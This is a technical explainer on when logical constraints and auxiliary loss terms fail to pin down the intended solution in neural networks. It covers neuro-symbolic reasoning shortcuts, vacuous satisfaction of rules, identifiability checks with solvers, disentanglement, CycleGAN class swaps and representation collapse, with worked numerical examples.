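- In Stewart and Ermon's own example, the first network outputs 1 at Peach's location, so the second network can't look there. What remains looks the same as an image with Mario only, and yet the second network would have to give a different output.
- If the first network detects Mario without Peach, the second can't look at Mario on exactly those images, and so it can't detect that Mario is present.

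In the other two cases, the zone never hides anything the second network needs. These are "Mario absent" paired with "both or neither present", and "Mario without Peach" paired with "Peach absent". The design allows both pairings, but they are more contrived than the right solution and training may be less likely to find them.

The contrapositive swap requires no extra ability, because a network that can detect Mario from one region can detect his absence by inverting its last step. The zone doesn't interfere either, because under the swap the first network outputs 1 only when neither character is in the image. But if Peach and Mario ever stand within two cells of each other, the zone may prevent the second network from detecting Mario, and then the right solution breaks the rule while the swapped one doesn't.

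So the perfect result on 128 images shows that training reached the right solution, but the loss and the design do not fully explain why. Stewart and Ermon do not say how many runs they trained or whether any ended in the swap. In Chen and Zhang's work on rock strength, a similar ambiguity inverted the results of half the runs.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes the relabellings that a rule permits from those that an architecture can realise and those that training selects. In one experiment, networks learned to read handwritten digits from the results of arithmetic on them. In all 94 cases where a network got the right result from misread digits, the result was a product of zero. If one digit is 0, the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead. At twelve other target values, the architecture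 could have realised a wrong relabelling, but no such errors occurred. This suggests that many possible false solutions never appear in practice. It doesn't show whether the contrapositive swap is one of them, since the swap is about as simple as the right solution.

### Unequal frequencies

The balance term treats the three kinds of image as equally common. If their true frequencies are known and differ, using them as targets can break some of the ties. Suppose 150 of 300 images contain both characters, 90 contain only Mario and 60 contain neither. The right solution outputs (1, 1) on 150 images, (0, 1) on 90 and (0, 0) on 60. Stewart and Ermon's false solution outputs (0, 1) on 60 images and (0, 0) on 90, and the contrapositive swap outputs (1, 1) on 60 and (0, 0) on 150. When all three frequencies differ, only the correct one of the six relabellings matches them.

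If two of the frequencies are equal, one false solution remains. For example, the contrapositive swap remains if images with both characters are as common as images with neither. Small batches also make unequal frequencies hard to tell apart. A batch of 16 would contain on average 4.8 Mario-only images and 3.2 images with neither character, but each count typically varies by nearly 2 from batch to batch. Training would have to combine the counts from many batches to distinguish them reliably.

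Unequal frequencies can do harm if nobody corrects for them. Relabelling the pairs changes the spread term but not the total balance penalty. The first network's output separates the images labelled (1, 1) from all the others, and the second's separates those labelled (0, 0). The more common these two kinds of image are, the greater the spread, so the spread term favours giving the output (0, 1) to the rarest kind.

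That is the right choice only if Mario-only images are the rarest. Suppose instead that 150 images contain only Mario, 90 contain both characters and 60 contain neither. The standard deviations of the right solution add up to 0.86. Those of a false solution that outputs (0, 1) when neither character is present add up to 0.96, so it gets a lower loss than the right one. The contrapositive swap always ties with the right solution on spread, because both output (0, 1) for Mario-only images. Stewart and Ermon do not report how common each kind of image was in their data.

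### Satisfying a rule by never asserting its premise

The spread and balance terms also rule out a Peach network that always outputs 0. Without such terms, this kind of vacuous satisfaction is one of the most common ways for training to fail on a rule "if P then Q", where P is the premise and Q is the conclusion.

In the digit task of Li and colleagues, the network can learn about sixes only from the rule that an image which reads as a 9 upside down is a 6. This rule is equivalent to its contrapositive, that an image which is not a 6 does not read as a 9 upside down. At the start of training, the network has not learned to output 6 for anything, so it breaks the rule when it reads an upside-down 6 as a 9. It can remove the penalty either by learning to output 6 for the upright image or by no longer reading the upside-down one as a 9, but only the first teaches it to recognise a 6.

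The usual penalties tend to push training towards the second. Let $x$ be the network's confidence in the premise and $y$ its confidence in the conclusion. A common penalty is $x(1-y)$, which is large when the network is confident in the premise but not in the conclusion. Increasing $x$ raises the penalty at a rate of $1-y$, and increasing $y$ lowers it at a rate of $x$.

An image unrelated to the rule, with $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.1$, has a penalty of only 0.09, but it pushes the premise down with a strength of 0.9 and the conclusion up with a strength of 0.1. An image that clearly breaks the rule, with $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.1$, pushes on both with a strength of 0.9. The unrelated image pushes the premise down just as hard as the one that breaks the rule, and most images in a dataset are usually unrelated to any particular rule.

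He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, showed this with a small artificial dataset of blue circles, green squares, red triangles and grey stars. They gave the network labels for the shapes but not the colours, along with one rule, "if blue then circle", and trained it with a logarithmic version of the same penalty. The initial model predicted the colours correctly, but by the end of training it never predicted blue. When they reversed the rule to "if circle then blue", the network even got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them.

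Their remedy gives less weight to examples with a small penalty. One version ignores every example whose penalty is below a threshold, and another squares each penalty. For the two images above, squaring reduces the unrelated image's push on the premise from 0.9 to 0.16 and increases the relevant image's from 0.9 to 1.46.

They tested this on sums in which photographs of ten kinds of object stood for the ten digits. With one labelled photograph per kind, an ordinary logical penalty gave an accuracy of 19.0%, and squaring it gave 85.8%. With eight per kind, the ordinary penalty still gave only 18.9%. On a second task, with 100 kinds of object and rules such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish", the remedy made almost no difference. With one label per kind, the best version reached 23.6%, compared with 23.0% for a network trained without rules. Knowing that a picture shows a fish does little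 to narrow down which fish it is, so avoiding vacuous satisfaction helps only if the rule contains enough information.

### Recording how a rule is satisfied

Li and colleagues changed the penalty itself. They rewrite "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and give each half its own cost. In simplified form, the cost of "not P" is $x$ and the cost of "Q" is $1-y$. The penalty $x(1-y)$ multiplies the two, so once $x$ is close to zero there is almost no push left on the conclusion. Li and colleagues take a weighted average instead:

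$$\min_{0 \le \tau \le 1} \; \big[\, \tau x + (1-\tau)(1-y) \,\big]$$

The weight $\tau$, called a dual variable, records which half the network is using to satisfy the rule. It starts at 0.5 and changes gradually during training. While $\tau$ is below 1, training still pushes on the conclusion, however small $x$ has become. Over time, $\tau$ moves towards the half that is easier to satisfy. In the digit task, the labelled nines presumably help, because a network that has learned to recognise nines will tend to read upside-down sixes as nines, which makes "not P" hard to satisfy. A second part of the method automatically sets the weight of the rule relative to the labels.

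A network trained without the rule read 72.6% of upside-down sixes as nines. In those cases the premise was true, and the rule could have taught it something. Li and colleagues tried four earlier methods of training on the rule, one of them in two versions. These raised the share of sixes that obeyed the rule to between 44.2% and 97.0%, but none of them recognised a single 6. With the dual variables, the network recognised 97.7% of the sixes. It also recognised 75.2% of the sixes in a separate collection of handwritten digits. Its overall accuracy on that collection was 80.2%, close to the 82.1% of a network trained with all the labels.

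The next table compares accuracy on this task and three others. Brackets show the share of cases that obeyed the rule. DL2, one of the earlier methods, multiplies the losses of the two halves.

| Task | No rule | DL2 | Dual variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with unlabelled sixes | 89.4% (27.4%) | 89.3% (91.3%) | 98.8% (98.9%) |
| Handwritten formulas, 2% labelled | 57.4% (64.0%) | 62.9% (57.5%) | 65.1% (82.4%) |
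| Handwritten formulas, 5% labelled | 75.6% (81.5%) | 79.3% (86.6%) | 79.5% (92.8%) |
| Photographs in 100 classes (ResNet50) | 46.6% (48.5%) | 45.3% (78.4%) | 56.0% (87.2%) |
| Shortest distances, average error | 2.07 (43.9%) | 2.68 (65.3%) | 1.87 (69.0%) |

The last row is another case where a network can obey the rules and still be wrong. The rules were that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and that a detour through C is never shorter than the shortest distance. A network that outputs zero for every distance satisfies both. DL2 made the network obey these rules more often but also made its distances less accurate.

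The digit task is probably a favourable test for the dual variables. Only the sixes lack labels, so no label counteracts a push towards "this is a 6" on the images where that answer is right. In the formula and photograph tasks, the unlabelled images are of many kinds, and the improvement over the best earlier method is much smaller, at 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points on formulas and 1.8 points on photographs with this network. The best earlier method on photographs, which is not in the table, reached 54.2%.

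The dual variables also leave the solution set unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that once the weights have settled, the loss is zero exactly when the rule holds, so a network that never reads an upside-down image as a 9 still has zero loss. The method makes training less likely to end at that solution but doesn't exclude it. This may be why the method recognised none of the sixes when Takemura and Inoue reran the task in a different set-up.

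## When do constraints determine a single answer?

Constraints are sufficient when they determine a single answer, and statisticians then call the intended function identifiable. For some tasks, we can check this before training by listing every way of labeling the inputs that satisfies the constraints. The usual example is digit addition, in which a network learns to identify handwritten digits from only their sums.

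### Two small addition problems

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, begin with four kinds of image, which show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Write $n_0$ for the name that the network gives to images of 0, $n_1$ for the name it gives to images of 1, and so on. The training data pair images of 0 with images of 3, and images of 1 with images of 2. Both totals are 3:

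$$n_0 + n_3 = 3, \qquad n_1 + n_2 = 3$$

Suppose the network must use each of the four names exactly once. The only pairs of different names that add up to 3 are 0 and 3, and 1 and 2. Either pair can go with either equation, and each pair can go in either order, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mappings. One of the eight maps 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, so every sum is correct even though every digit is wrong.

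Now suppose somebody labels the images of 1, so that $n_1 = 1$. Then $n_2$ must be 2, and the names 0 and 3 can go to the other two kinds of image in either order, so two mappings remain. The paper's introduction gives four, but the worked version of this case in its appendix gives two. Four would be correct if the network could use a name more than once, but then there would have been 16 mappings to begin with.

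The second problem is the earlier one with the sums 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6, where three readings fit the data. Researchers call it MNIST-Half, after the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The names run from 0 to 4. The first two sums force $n_0 = 0$ and $n_1 = 1$. The other two give $n_3 = 5 - n_2$ and $n_4 = 6 - n_2$, so the choice of $n_2$ determines everything else. It has to be at least 2, because otherwise $n_4$ would be larger than 4:

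| Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Names used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | none (right) |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In MNIST-Half, only the correct mapping is left if different digits must have different names. The same requirement left eight mappings in the first problem, where each digit occurs in only one sum. MNIST-Half is more tightly constrained because the digit 2 occurs in two different sums.

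### What causes reasoning shortcuts, and how many there are

The wrong readings in both problems are reasoning shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out what causes them and how to count them. They study systems in which a network names the concepts in an input, such as digits, and a fixed rule then computes a final answer from them, such as their sum. Training compares only the final answer with the correct one.

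One example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops the car every time it should. The mistake becomes dangerous if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

To count the solutions, let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, $\beta$ the rule, and $\alpha$ a relabelling that turns the true concepts into the ones the network reports. The number of solutions is

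$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}$$

The expression $\mathbb{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, so the sum counts the relabellings that never change a final answer. All of them are shortcuts except the one that leaves every concept as it is. The formula also contains the four causes that Marconato and colleagues identify:

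- The rule $\beta$ may give the same final answer for many combinations of concepts, and then many relabellings pass.
- The training data may lack some combinations, and each missing combination removes a condition.
- The training objective checks final answers and nothing else.
- The architecture determines $\mathcal{A}$, the set of relabellings that the network is able to carry out.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) derives a simple formula for the number of solutions when the data contain every combination and the network can carry out any relabelling. Let $m_y$ be the number of combinations with the final answer $y$. The network can read each of these combinations as any of the $m_y$, so there are $m_y^{m_y}$ ways to read them all, and the number of solutions is the product of these terms over all answers. For example, the parity of three bits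 is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each parity has four combinations, so there are $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ solutions. Even if different combinations must have different readings, $4! \times 4! = 576$ remain.

For the sum of two digits from 0 to 9, the same formula gives about $5 \times 10^{78}$ solutions. Nearly all of them require the network to look at both images together. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that such a network could report 8 and 2 for every pair that adds up to 10 without ever learning to read a digit.

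Trained networks do learn these shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues tested three methods of combining networks with logic on three-bit parity and on digit addition. Among networks whose final answers were nearly perfect, all of those trained on parity had learned a shortcut. On addition, the shares were 96.7%, 82.9% and 100% for the three methods. More data of the same kind could not have helped, because the training data already contained every combination of bits or digits. The shortcuts disappeared when the architecture made each concept depend only on its own part of the input.

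When a network reads each image separately and learns from sums, pairs of the same digit determine how it must read that digit. For example, 4+4=8 forces it to read a 4 as a 4, because no other digit added to itself makes 8. The full data contain such a pair for every digit, so only the correct solution remains. MNIST-Half has only one such pair, 0+0. Pairs of equal bits don't help with the parity of two bits, because 0 and 0 have the same parity as 1 and 1, so a network that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere still always gets the parity right.

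This argument also tells us how accurate the sums must be before we can trust the digits. Each of the ten digits has nine wrong names, so there are 90 possible misreadings. Suppose misreading number $i$ affects a fraction $e_i$ of all images, and the fractions add up to $\varepsilon$. Two images drawn independently both have that misreading with probability $e_i^2$, and their sum is then wrong. The 90 squares add up to at least $\varepsilon^2/90$, so

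$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{90 \times (\text{share of wrong sums})}$$

If one sum in 10,000 is wrong, at most 9.5% of the digits are wrong, but at one sum in 100 the limit rises to 95%, which is useless. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a general version by Wang and colleagues, in which the square root becomes a $k$-th root for rules that combine $k$ inputs, so the guarantee for a sum of ten digits is much weaker.

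Reading each image separately is not enough to guarantee the correct digits if the training data lack some combinations. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Marconato and colleagues used three methods to train networks that read each digit separately. The networks had F1 scores, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, between 85.1% and 99.3% on the sums and at most 0.3% on the digits.

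The same problem can occur with real images. On driving scenes with 21 concepts, one of the methods scored 71.4% on the driving actions but only 39.4% on the concepts. A network trained on concept labels scored 60.3% on the concepts.

If two relabellings fit the data, infinitely many mixtures of them usually fit too. Given images of a 2 and a 3, a network could assign probability one half to "2 and 3" and one half to "3 and 2". The sum is 5 either way, so the loss is zero. This mixture arguably represents the uncertainty best, since the sum gives no evidence for one reading over the other. But many systems assign probabilities to each digit independently. If such a system treated each image as equally likely to be a 2 or a 3, it would also assign probability one quarter to each of "2 and 2" and "3 and 3", which have the wrong sums. Training therefore pushes these systems towards a single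 reading. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the result as a model that picks one of several readings with no evidence to prefer it.

We don't have to count the mixtures separately. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* restates a theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues showing that if the right relabelling is the only one that fits, a network with perfect final answers has the right concepts. The theorem assumes that the reasoning stage gives its top answer a lower probability when the network splits its probability between concepts that lead to different answers.

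### Why there is no general limit on the error

Very good final answers do not, in general, limit how wrong a network can be about the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents a result by Yang and colleagues showing that, unless every final answer in the data fits exactly one combination of concepts, some function has zero loss on the final answers and an unlimited loss on the concepts.

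The condition that each final answer fits only one combination of concepts is very hard to meet. Three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) have eight combinations. "Go" fits only a green light with no red light and no pedestrian, while "stop" fits the other seven combinations. In digit addition, only the sums 0 and 18 fit a single pair. If every final answer met the condition, the answers would amount to concept labels, and there would be no need for a rule.

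The concept loss can be unlimited even if a network misreads only one kind of image. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right concepts. It is 0.7 for $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 for $p = 0.01$, and it goes to infinity as $p$ approaches zero. A network that is certain of a wrong reading for one kind of image therefore has an infinite average loss. In MNIST-Half, the misreading of 2, 3 and 4 has an infinite concept loss even though it always reads 0 and 1 correctly. The theorem also assumes that the network can compute any function. The limit derived above for digit addition doesn't contradict the theorem, because that limit applies only to networks that read each image separately.

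No guarantee can cover every task, so we have to look at each one separately. According to the same introduction, He and Li proved in 2025 that the concepts in such a task are learnable exactly when a certain constraint satisfaction problem has only one solution.

### Testing for uniqueness

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of unknowns, the values each can take, and rules that the values must obey together. Sudoku is an example. Takemura and colleagues treat the network's reading of each kind of image as an unknown and the possible names as its values. A task is free of shortcuts if the intended mapping from kinds of image to names is the only solution. Most of their theory assumes that this mapping is one-to-one, so each name is used exactly once.

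One test is to swap two names and check whether the rules still hold. In MNIST-Half, swapping 2 and 3 changes the sum for the images of 2 and 4 from 6 to 3+4=7, which breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues call a set of rules discriminative if swapping any two names in a valid mapping always makes it invalid. Uniqueness requires this property, because if the intended mapping is the only valid one, any swap produces a different mapping, which must break a rule.

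It is not sufficient, as their counterexample shows. There are three kinds of image and three names, and each reading must be one more than the reading before it, with 0 following 2:

$$n_1 \equiv n_0 + 1 \pmod 3, \qquad n_2 \equiv n_1 + 1 \pmod 3$$

The intended mapping is (0, 1, 2). Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), which breaks the first rule because 0 does not follow 1. Every other swap also fails. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) obey both rules, because the rules fix the order of the names around a circle but not the starting point. Moving the starting point changes all three names at once, so no test that changes two names at a time can detect it. One label would fix the starting point and rule out both false mappings.

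Connecting all the images through rules is neither sufficient nor necessary for a unique solution. Shortcuts exist in the first addition problem partly because no rule connects the two pairs of images. But in the counterexample, the rules connect all three readings and shortcuts still exist. In MNIST-Half with distinct names, no rule connects the images of 0 and 1 to the others, yet the solution is unique. Takemura and colleagues leave open what a complete set of simple conditions would be.

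Without such conditions, a computer can still search for shortcuts. One procedure gives the rules to a solver, a general program for logical puzzles, and first checks that the intended mapping obeys them. The solver then searches for a different mapping that also obeys them. If none exists, the task has no one-to-one shortcuts. The procedure requires no images or training, but someone has to write down the rules and the intended meaning of each output.

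If the solver finds a false mapping, a repair procedure picks an output that the mapping gets wrong and adds a rule that fixes that output to its correct name. It repeats this until the solver finds no more false mappings. In the first addition problem, suppose the solver finds (0, 2, 1, 3). The procedure adds $n_1 = 1$, which leaves the right mapping and (3, 1, 2, 0). It then adds $n_0 = 0$, which leaves only the right mapping. Every round removes at least one false mapping and never the right one, so the procedure always finishes, though it may add more rules than necessary.

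These searches can be very slow. Deciding whether the solution is unique is coNP-complete. A false mapping is quick to check once found, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every large problem, that none exists. Counting the false mappings is #P-complete, which computer scientists believe is even harder. Choosing the smallest set of corrections from a given list is NP-hard, so it has no known fast method either.

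### How many labels settle the matter

Suppose $k$ incorrect mappings satisfy the constraints along with the correct one, there are $r$ possible labels, and we can ask a person for the true label of an image. Each answer divides the remaining mappings into at most $r$ groups, so we need at least $\lceil \log_r(k+1) \rceil$ answers to be sure of identifying the correct mapping. Takemura and colleagues also give an upper bound, the number of outputs on which the mappings that satisfy the constraints disagree.

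In the first addition problem, $k = 7$ and $r = 4$. The lower limit is $\log_4 8 = 1.5$, which rounds up to two labels, and the upper limit is four. Two are enough, because a label for the images of 0 removes six of the eight mappings and a label for the images of 1 removes one of the remaining two. A good general strategy is to request a label for the output that has the most different names among the remaining mappings.

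These numbers are small because they assume the network classifies all images of a digit in the same way, so that one label covers them all. A real network could classify upright 4s correctly and slanted ones as 3s, just as the walking man's position could be mirrored in only some scenes. A label for one upright 4 would then not determine how the network classifies the slanted ones. A real network would therefore need at least two labels, and possibly more.

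Takemura and colleagues tried their procedures on eight benchmarks. The solver stopped counting at 10,000 mappings. The last column shows how many outputs the repair procedure had to fix when the network could use names more than once:

| Benchmark | Outputs | False mappings | False one-to-one mappings | Outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
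| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (pairs of objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

On the arithmetic tasks, the rules exclude most of the wrong mappings, and one or two corrections exclude the rest. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix every output, which amounts to labelling everything. However, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight invented examples for the four benchmarks without digits, and with a full training set the rules might exclude many more mappings.

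The two failures are hard to explain. Each round fixes a new output, so CLE4EVR should need at most 8 rounds and SDD-OIA at most 21, and the procedure could run for up to 100. The programs that produced those two rows may differ from the procedure in the paper.

Xu found another difficulty with these four benchmarks. Takemura and colleagues also analyse shortcuts through symmetries, which are ways of exchanging names that turn every valid mapping into a valid one. Under their definition, a symmetry must exchange the names in the same way for every output, and there must be as many names as outputs. That works for digits, but CLE4EVR has colours, shapes and materials, and a colour can't be exchanged with a shape.

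Xu tried to make the definition fit by numbering the values of each attribute and using one shared list of numbers. CLE4EVR requires two objects to match in colour, shape and material, which allows 12 combinations. With the shared list, symmetries failed to connect 90.91% of the pairs of valid combinations. When each attribute had its own exchanges, symmetries connected all the pairs. With the shared list, which shape stood apart from the others also depended on the order of the shapes in a settings file. Xu claims that the symmetry analysis needs a translation step that the paper does not specify, but doesn't claim that the published counts are wrong.

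### Factors that can be rotated

So far there have been finitely many names to exchange. If the outputs are continuous quantities, there can be infinitely many false solutions that fit equally well. Suppose two hidden factors determine each image, say the size $z_1$ and the brightness $z_2$ of an object, and that they are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

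It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new factors

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The rotated factors $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A process that starts from $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, undoes the rotation and then draws the object produces the same images with the same frequencies. But a change in size alone changes both new factors. Even someone who knew the distribution of the images perfectly couldn't tell whether the underlying factors were size and brightness or these two mixtures.

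Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this also happens with distributions other than bell curves. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one and the joint distribution stays the same. One way is to stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. The theorem covers only independent factors, but in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

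This theorem is the basis for the earlier claim that no method can recover the true factors of arbitrary data from unlabelled samples. Real data are not arbitrary, however, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* says that some models might naturally converge to the right factors. To test whether existing methods do, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings of each, 50 random starts and seven collections of simple images. Each model compressed an image into ten numbers and reconstructed the image from them. Training also included a penalty, which in most of the methods discouraged dependence between the numbers.

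The penalties mostly worked as intended, and the numbers the models sampled for each image were largely uncorrelated. But whether those numbers matched the true factors depended more on the random start and the settings than on the method. Although inductive bias sometimes led to a good solution, Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify those runs without knowing the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on other data. Independence is a necessary constraint here but not a sufficient one, because the models could satisfy it with the wrong factors.

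An additional observed variable can change this. Suppose the images come from two places, and we know which image comes from which. In the first place, size and brightness both have a variance of 1. In the second, size has a variance of 4 and brightness still has a variance of 1. The factors are independent in both places, and the same process draws the images. If we rotate the factors by an angle $\theta$, their covariance is

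$$\sin\theta \cos\theta \, \big(\mathrm{Var}(z_1) - \mathrm{Var}(z_2)\big)$$

For images from the first place, the covariance between the rotated factors is zero at every angle. For images from the second, it is 1.5 after a rotation by 45 degrees, so the rotated factors are no longer independent. Only quarter turns keep the covariance at zero in both places, and they swap the factors or reverse their signs. Knowing where each image comes from therefore identifies the factors up to these harmless differences, even though nobody has labelled size or brightness.

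In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind, which also cover factors that combine in non-linear ways. These results require the distributions of the factors to change enough with the observed variable. If size and brightness also had equal variances in the second place, the rotation would be possible again.

### Swapped classes in image translation

Unpaired image translation has both kinds of ambiguity. The task is to turn images from one collection into the style of another, such as handwritten digits into photographs of house numbers, without examples of matching pairs. CycleGAN (2017) trains two networks, one for each direction. One part of the loss requires the translated images to have the same distribution as the real images in the target collection. The other part, cycle consistency, requires an image translated there and back to match the original.

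Both requirements are necessary for a faithful translation, but a network can meet them while turning every 3 into a 5 and every 5 into a 3. If the two digits are equally common, the translated collection still matches the target collection, and the second network can undo the swap on the way back. With ten equally common digits, there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to match the classes, and all of them can have zero loss. Unequal frequencies rule out complete swaps but not partial ones. If 12% of the images in both collections are 3s and 8% are 5s, a complete swap would change these proportions and raise the loss. But the network could in principle exchange all the 5s with two thirds of the 3s, chosen by some detail of the handwriting, without changing the proportions.

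## Which extra conditions rule out wrong solutions, and what do they assume?

If a constraint is necessary but not sufficient, designers can add a condition that the right solution meets and the wrong ones don't. Stewart and Ermon call these additions sufficiency terms. Each term rules out only some wrong solutions. For example, a reward for varied outputs prevents constant solutions but doesn't stop a network from swapping the labels of two digits. Each term also relies on an assumption about the data that the original constraint did not include, and if that assumption is false, the term can exclude the right solution.

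### Keeping image representations from collapsing

The walking-man network needed a reward for spread because a constant output obeyed its rule perfectly. Self-supervised image learning has the same problem on a much larger scale. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that people can later train simple classifiers on the embeddings. During training, the encoder must give the same embedding to two altered versions, or views, of each image, such as two different crops. It can meet this requirement by giving every image the same embedding, whatever the image contains.

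VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, uses three terms:

- The invariance term is the squared distance between the embeddings of the two views.
- The variance term takes the standard deviation $s$ of each coordinate across a batch of images. It adds $1 - s$ if $s$ is below 1 and nothing otherwise.
- The covariance term squares the covariance of every pair of different coordinates, adds up the squares and divides by the number of coordinates.

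Take four images and embeddings with two coordinates, and suppose the two views always agree, so that the invariance term is zero. The other two terms, with the variance term averaged over the coordinates, are then:

| Embeddings of the four images | Variance term | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.78 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

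The first row shows complete collapse. In the second row, the embeddings vary, but the second number in each only repeats the first. Researchers call this dimensional collapse. Only the third row has zero loss.

There are 24 ways to assign the four images to the four corners in the third row, and all have the same loss. This is usually harmless, because a later classifier can learn what each corner represents. The property that determines an image's corner matters more. If both views of a photograph show the same background, the encoder could encode the background and ignore the animal in front of it. The method therefore assumes that the two views share whatever later users will care about.

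Covariance also misses some kinds of dependence. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) gives an example in which the embeddings form an X. The first coordinate follows a standard normal distribution, and the second equals either the first or its negative, with equal probability. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg does not penalise them, even though the second differs from the first only in sign. The paper also proves, more generally, that matching any finite number of moments (averages of powers, such as variance) does not determine a distribution.

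The SIGReg penalty compares the whole distribution of embeddings with a target. It projects the embeddings onto random directions and penalises any difference between each projection and a standard bell curve. Suppose the embeddings form an X centred on zero, with half the points on each of two perpendicular arms. Projecting them onto one arm puts every point from the other arm exactly at zero, which would not happen with a bell curve. If the projections match in every direction, the embeddings must form an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in all directions. A large encoder trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, using only a linear classifier on top of its embeddings.

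*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that SIGReg is too weak in practice and that its target is too strict. To measure its strength, Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates that spanned fewer than 64 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. SIGReg's test accepted every batch that spanned 48 dimensions and 90% of those that spanned 32.

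Projecting onto more directions didn't help, because the limit comes from the size of the batch. If embeddings fill 48 of 64 dimensions, their spread differs between directions by 0.010, according to Das and Chaudhari's formula. Chance alone produces differences of about 0.008 in a batch of 256, but only 0.002 in a batch of 1,024, and at that size the test rejected the batches. Although these embeddings were worst cases built to pass the test, Das and Chaudhari also found that real LeJEPA embeddings have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates throughout training.

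They argue that an isotropic Gaussian target works against the main training objective when some images are ambiguous, because it requires an embedding's length to be independent of its direction. The penalty for disagreement between views grows with the square of the length, so it is lowest when ambiguous images, whose views disagree most, have short embeddings. Suppose the views of a clear image disagree in direction by 0.1 and those of an ambiguous image by 0.4, and that one embedding has length 1 and the other length 2. The total penalty is 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.7 if the ambiguous image has the longer embedding, and 0.4 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 if it has the shorter one.

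On ImageNet-100, a smaller benchmark, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. Matching the lengths and directions separately gave 80.0% with independence enforced and 81.0% without it. On ImageNet-1k, the final version of the method, PolarReg, matched LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 points higher. Balestriero and LeCun justified the Gaussian as the safest choice when nobody knows what the embeddings will be used for. Their argument concerns the worst possible task, and recognising objects in photographs is apparently not close to that case.

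### When 95% of cases belong to one class

Terms that reward balance can do more damage when the outputs have a fixed meaning. Suppose a network must sort 1,000 factory parts into sound and defective, and 950 of them are sound. A common balance term rewards the entropy of the outputs, which is 1 bit if the network uses both classes equally and 0 if it uses only one.

| Parts that the network calls defective | Number | Entropy | Accuracy |
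|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 bits | 95% |
| The 50 defective parts | 50 | 0.29 bits | 100% |
| The 50 defective parts and 450 sound ones | 500 | 1 bit | 55% |
| All parts from one of two equally used machines | 500 | 1 bit | 50% |

The term ranks the right answers above the constant output but below both even splits. The last row assumes that both machines produce equally many defects, so that network has learned nothing about defects and still gets the maximum reward. Rewarding the standard deviation also favors an even split, because the standard deviation is 0.50 for an even split and 0.22 for the right answers.

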